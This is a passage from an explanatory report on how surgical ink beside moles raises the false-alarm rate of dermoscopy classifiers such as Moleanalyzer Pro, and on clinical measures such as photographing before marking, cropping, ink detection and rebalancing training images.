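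All of these methods need someone to label the artifact in every training picture, although Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei say that untrained people can usually spot ink and rulers quickly. In *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that doesn't need these labels. Their network has two branches, one meant for features of the disease and one for everything else, and training penalises any information the branches share. It beat the best competing method by 3.8 percentage points in balanced accuracy on ISIC 2019. This test didn't compare marked and unmarked pictures of the same lesion, so the network's scores may still rise when there is ink beside a mole.

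## How much does ink matter in clinical use, and how should marked images be handled?

Retraining has so far weakened networks' response to ink but not removed it, so clinics that use a classifier have to deal with the effect themselves. The size of the problem depends on how many of their images contain ink and which moles their doctors choose to score.

### False alarms among 1,000 moles

At the error rates of the 2019 study, the classifier would call 159 of 1,000 benign nevi malignant on clean skin (confidence interval 102 to 240) and 542 if all of them had ink beside them (448 to 633). Even between the nearest ends of these intervals, the difference is about 200 false alarms.

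Suppose the same clinic also sees 20 melanomas. Without ink, the program would flag 19 of them, and about one warning in nine would be correct. With ink beside every lesion, it would flag all 20, but only one warning in 28 would be correct. The doctor still decides what to remove, so a false alarm does not automatically lead to surgery. With so many false alarms, though, doctors would either remove many harmless moles or stop taking the warnings seriously.

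Few clinics ink every mole before photographing it. The table varies only the share of nevi that are inked, on the assumption that ink has the same average effect as in Heidelberg.

| Nevi with ink beside them | False alarms per 1,000 nevi | Of which due to ink |
|---|---|---|
| None | 159 | 0 |
| 2.3%, as in the ISIC count | 168 | 9 |
| 10% | 197 | 38 |
| 48%, as in the photographs Pfau and colleagues used | 343 | 184 |
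| All | 542 | 383 |

If clinics marked moles as rarely as the ISIC pictures suggest, ink would cause about one false alarm in 19 and have little effect on a health service's total errors. But a mole with an ink dot beside it has a 54% chance of a false alarm instead of 16%, however rare ink is elsewhere.

Ink also tends to appear beside the moles for which a false alarm is most misleading. A doctor who is watching a mole may put a dot beside it at the second visit so that the photographer can find it. The program could then score an unchanged mole 0.1 in spring, without the dot, and 0.9 in autumn, with it. Doctors treat change over a few months as one of the better signs of melanoma, so this jump looks like evidence of the disease.

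The other reason real figures will differ is the choice of moles. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested Moleanalyzer Pro on 373 lesions that four general practitioners at two skin cancer clinics in Queensland, Australia, suspected were melanoma. The doctors photographed each lesion, removed it and sent it to a pathologist. They requested the score only after the consultation, so it could not influence the decision to operate. The pathologists found 114 melanomas. The program flagged 120 of the other 259 lesions, or 463 per 1,000, nearly three times the Heidelberg rate on clean skin.

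Ink probably isn't the main reason for the false alarms. If these lesions behaved like the Heidelberg nevi, about four in five would have needed ink beside them to produce that many. With that much ink, marked melanomas should have scored high too, but the program missed 42 of the 114. Its AUC was only 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other. Every lesion had worried a doctor with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience, so the benign ones were probably much harder to classify than the Heidelberg nevi. Miller and colleagues suspect that the training images also play a part, because a single collection may not suit every skin type.

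They calculate that a "malignant" result multiplied the odds of melanoma by only 1.4, and cite 10 as the threshold for clinical usefulness. In Heidelberg, the factor was 6.0 on clean skin and 1.8 on ink-marked skin.

The figure of 159 is therefore probably too low for the moles that doctors most want a second opinion on. Ink would have fewer correct results to change among such moles, but the total number of false alarms would be higher. If ink pushed the same share of the remaining nevi over the cut-off as in Heidelberg, about 46%, the 463 false alarms would rise to roughly 710.

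### Could unmarked melanomas score too low?

A network that relies on ink should score unmarked lesions slightly lower, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

factor for an unmarked lesion = (1 − share of melanomas with a mark) ÷ (1 − share of nevi with a mark)

The table applies this to the ISIC count and to three invented training sets, two of which appeared earlier. It assumes that the network combines the evidence perfectly and that its scores are true probabilities. The last column shows which melanomas the network would miss because they have no ink, identified by the scores that a network that ignored ink would give them.

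| Melanomas with ink | Nevi with ink | Factor for a marked lesion | Factor for an unmarked lesion | Unmarked melanomas missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (ISIC count) | 2.3% | 1.04 | 1.00 | Almost none |
| 11.3% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 0.91 | Scores of 0.50 to 0.52 |
| 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 | Scores of 0.50 to 0.58 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 | Scores of 0.50 to 0.82 |

The two factors can differ in size. In the second row, a mark multiplies the odds of melanoma by more than five, while its absence changes them by less than a tenth, because most melanomas in that training set are also unmarked. A network could therefore produce many false alarms on marked moles and still score unmarked melanomas almost correctly. It would score unmarked melanomas much too low only if doctors had marked most of the melanomas in the training images.

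Ink in training images could also do harm indirectly, by reducing how much a network learns about melanomas themselves. If the penalty for a melanoma is −ln(p), where p is the network's melanoma score, the correction backpropagated from the last layer is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a network would score a melanoma 0.60 from its pigment alone, but scores it 0.95 because there is ink beside it. The correction shrinks from 0.40 to 0.05, so the network learns an eighth as much from that picture about what melanomas look like. The effect is trivial if one melanoma in forty has ink, but could be large if most do.

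The Heidelberg melanomas can't show whether either of these things happened. Nearly all of the 23 scored close to the maximum without ink, so the set included hardly any melanomas that the program underrated. The pictures came from a library, so these melanomas may also have been more typical than the ones a clinic finds early.

Winkler and colleagues changed the pictures but kept the network the same, so a larger set of melanomas would not show why the scores differ. If a melanoma scores 0.70 without ink and 0.95 with it, the ink may have inflated the second score, or the network may have lowered the first because ink was missing. To find out which, someone would have to compare the network with a second one trained on the same pictures without the ink.

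Two studies made partial comparisons of this kind. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's skewed network had almost the same AUC on the unmarked Heidelberg pictures as the networks that had unlearned ink. Pfau and colleagues found that balancing the ink across diagnoses made their network slightly worse on photographs without ink. Neither result suggests that the skewed ink made the networks much worse at detecting unmarked melanomas. However, the first comes from the same 23 easy melanomas, and an AUC can stay the same when the scores shift.

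The Queensland melanomas would be a better place to look for an effect of ink. Of the 114, 85 were still confined to the top layer of the skin, and none of the other 29 was thicker than a millimetre. The program flagged 60% of the first group and 72% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors most need help with thin melanomas like these, and many of them scored low enough for a change in either direction to be visible. Their thinness is enough to explain the low scores, and nothing in the study suggests that missing ink contributed.

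### Tests since 2019

No one seems to have repeated the ink experiment on a later version of Moleanalyzer Pro. The closest study is the Heidelberg group's own 2021 scale-bar study, which found that a later version still gave false alarms when certain rulers appeared beside a mole. The developers had therefore probably not stopped the program from reacting to objects at the edge of the picture, but this is not definite evidence about violet ink. The Queensland clinics used version 3.4.1.0 rather than version 6, so the field results may not apply to the current program either.

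The Heidelberg figures do not apply to other companies' classifiers, which were trained on different images. It isn't clear whether anyone has tested any of them on paired images with and without ink. The same is true of the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026, general-purpose systems that answer questions about photographs in words. Janizek and colleagues had such models in mind when they developed their method for finding shortcuts, and it would suit a test of ink. These models are trained on captioned images of all kinds, probably including many labelled photographs of surgical markings. They might therefore recognise ink as ink, or associate it with surgery and hence with cancer.

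Field studies could fill part of the gap if they recorded which pictures contained ink. Miller and colleagues describe the camera, the software version and the order of steps, with the photograph taken before the biopsy, but do not report whether any lesion had ink beside it. A doctor who removes a lesion at the same visit has little need to mark it, though one who examines the whole body before returning to the suspicious lesions might well do so. Miller and colleagues attached each score to its picture, so they could still check the 373 images for ink, exclude any that have it and recalculate the error rates.

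The effect of ink is easy to miss when comparing results across countries. The Australian study reports that earlier American and European studies of the same device found specificities between 78.8% and 88.9%, compared with about 54% in Australia. One of those European studies is the 2019 ink study, which found a specificity of 84.1% on unmarked skin, within that range, and 45.8% on marked skin, far below it. The range therefore appears to reflect the program's performance on unmarked images, while the Australian figure reflects its performance on all the images the clinics took, marked or not.

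Other researchers keep marked images on purpose. For *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a group in Gothenburg trained a network on 1,051 ordinary photographs to distinguish melanomas that had grown deeper into the skin from those still in its top layer. The group cropped out rulers where it could but left surgical markings in.

The Gothenburg dermatologists mention the risk that colleagues outline thick melanomas more often than thin ones, but they do not believe this happens once a doctor has decided to remove a lesion. Their view agrees with the earlier example, in which ink was no longer linked with melanoma among excised lesions, and all 1,551 lesions in their study required excision. However, they do not report how many thick and thin melanomas were marked. Thick melanomas could still be marked more often, because a dermatologist might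 remove a thin one on the spot but send a thick one to another surgeon in an operating theatre, where a mark is more likely.

The network's AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.81 for seven dermatologists, so if outlines helped it, they did not help much. The researchers published all 300 test pictures, 158 of in situ melanomas and 142 of invasive ones, so anyone could count the marks in each category and check the claim.

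### Guidance on ink

FotoFinder's instructions exclude skin near tattoos or other markings. Read literally, this covers a mole with surgical ink beside it, so a doctor who scores such a mole is using the program outside its instructions. The exclusion protects patients only if the doctor remembers it even when the image looks clear.

*Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology* (Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues, 2021) lists 25 items that developers and reviewers should look for in a study of a skin image classifier. All 19 members of ISIC's AI working group agreed to the list after a literature search and two rounds of comments. The second item covers image artifacts and gives pen markings as an example. It recommends describing how often such artifacts occur in the data, particularly those known to affect performance, and whether the test images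 resemble the training images in this respect.

They also recommend breaking down accuracy by artifact "if possible". This is often hard for ink because few images are marked. In a test set of 1,000 nevi with the ISIC share of ink, about 23 would be marked. If the classifier got 18 or 19 of those right, roughly 80%, the confidence interval would run from about 60% to 90%, too wide to tell a harmless effect from a serious one. Digitally adding ink to every image, as the Heidelberg group did for its melanomas, gives a far more precise estimate from the same images because each lesion is compared with itself.

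The checklist covers reports about algorithms, gives clinics no guidance on photographing moles, and helps only if authors use it. The Queensland paper appeared almost four years later and follows STROBE, a general reporting guideline for observational studies in medicine that was not written to address image artifacts.

### Photographing before marking

Doctors can follow the advice of Winkler and colleagues to keep ink out of the pictures by photographing the mole before marking it. This needs no new software, works for any classifier and gives the program the kind of picture most common in its training data, if ink is about as common there as in the ISIC images. If the surgeon also wants a photograph of the marked site, the doctor can take a second one from further away.

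Photographing lesions before marking them is difficult because it requires every doctor to work in the same order. Katragadda and colleagues noted in 2017 that dermatologists did not consistently follow any standard for photographing skin, and a new rule about ink would meet the same resistance. When someone forgets the rule, the program still returns a score, with no sign that anything went wrong.

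Photographing a mole before marking it adds very little work, since doctors who do both only have to swap the two steps. Under the Queensland protocol, all 373 lesions were photographed before biopsy, which suggests that busy clinics can keep to a fixed order for years. The change is more work when a patient has a hundred moles. A doctor checking the whole body with a hand lens will want to dot the doubtful ones and photograph them all at the end, and would otherwise have to fetch the camera for each one.

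Such a doctor could put the dot further away. A short arrow that starts three centimetres from the mole would guide the photographer and stay out of the picture. On skin crowded with moles, an arrow at that distance may point to the wrong one, and a clinic would have to weigh that risk against the risk of ink in the picture.

When a patient arrives with a circle already drawn by another doctor, the chance to photograph the lesion before marking has passed. Surgical ink is hard to wipe off, and removing a site mark just before surgery could lead the surgeon to operate in the wrong place. The doctor can do without the classifier's score or try to crop the ink out of the picture.

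### Cropping

Cropping images by hand worked very well in Heidelberg. It needs no second visit, and clinics can use it on old pictures, but the result may depend on how tightly a person draws the frame. Winkler and colleagues warn that automated cropping may do worse. The program must first find the lesion's border, which is faint in many early melanomas, and it may mistake an arc of ink around the mole for that border and leave the ink in the picture. It may also mistake the darkest part of the mole for the whole lesion and cut away the irregular margin that a doctor would want to see.

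Cropping also lowered the scores of the Heidelberg nevi below their scores in unmarked images, so it does more than remove ink. It did no harm on the 23 melanomas tested, but most of those were obvious. On thin melanomas like those in Queensland, cropping might lower the scores of melanomas as well as nevi, which would mean fewer false alarms but more missed cancers. Until someone tests this, cropping is reasonable for images that already contain ink, but a poor choice as a routine step for every image.

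### Detecting ink and asking for a new photograph

Software could check each picture for ink before scoring it and, if it found some, ask the doctor to take another. Bissoto and colleagues' ink detector did much worse on pictures from a second collection, so a company would have to train its detector on pictures from many clinics, with marks from many kinds of pen.

The detector's usefulness depends on how common ink is. The table assumes that the detector finds 90% of marked images and wrongly stops 5% of unmarked ones. Each row covers 1,000 nevi and again uses the Heidelberg rates.

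| Nevi with ink | Requests for a new photograph | Of which unnecessary | False alarms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (2.5%) | about 71 | 49 | 9 |
| 200 (20%) | 220 | 40 | 69 |

The doctor retakes eight pictures for every false alarm avoided in the first clinic and about three in the second. A retake takes less than a minute while the patient is still in the room, a small burden compared with an unnecessary operation. Doctors may still start ignoring the requests if most of them are pointless, so the detector is more useful in clinics that mark lesions often.

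An ink detector that looks for violet will sometimes wrongly identify the blue-violet pigment in a melanoma as ink. How the program handles this error matters more than how often it occurs. Prompting the doctor to look again does no harm, but blocking the score withholds a second opinion on lesions that need one, so the doctor should always be able to override the block.

### Changing the training pictures

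None of these measures changes how the network responds to ink. Leaving marked pictures out of future training sets, as Winkler and colleagues suggest, would remove any link between ink and diagnosis in those sets. In a collection like ISIC 2019, this would exclude only 2.5% of the pictures.

The Gothenburg group disagrees and argues that developers should train and test networks on imperfect, marked pictures, because that is what clinics produce. A network that has never seen ink can't have learned it as a sign of cancer, but it also hasn't had a chance to learn to tell ink from pigment. If part of the Heidelberg effect arose because ink resembles pigment, removing marked pictures from training would not reduce that part.

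A developer can avoid the choice by keeping the marked pictures and making ink equally common in every diagnosis, as Pfau and colleagues did. If there are too few marked pictures, the developer can paste strokes of many colours and shapes onto randomly chosen pictures. The network then trains on plenty of ink that doesn't help it predict the label. In their work, this closed the performance gap between marked and unmarked photographs, but performance on the unmarked ones fell somewhat. Unlike unlearning, this method does not force the network to discard all information about ink.

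The case for including marked pictures is much stronger for testing than for training. A company that removes ink from both sets can report a high specificity without knowing how its product behaves when there is a pen mark beside the lesion. It could add the same set of strokes to every test picture and publish the specificity with and without them, which would require no new patients. Doctors would then know whether they need to worry about ink at all, or only about certain colours.
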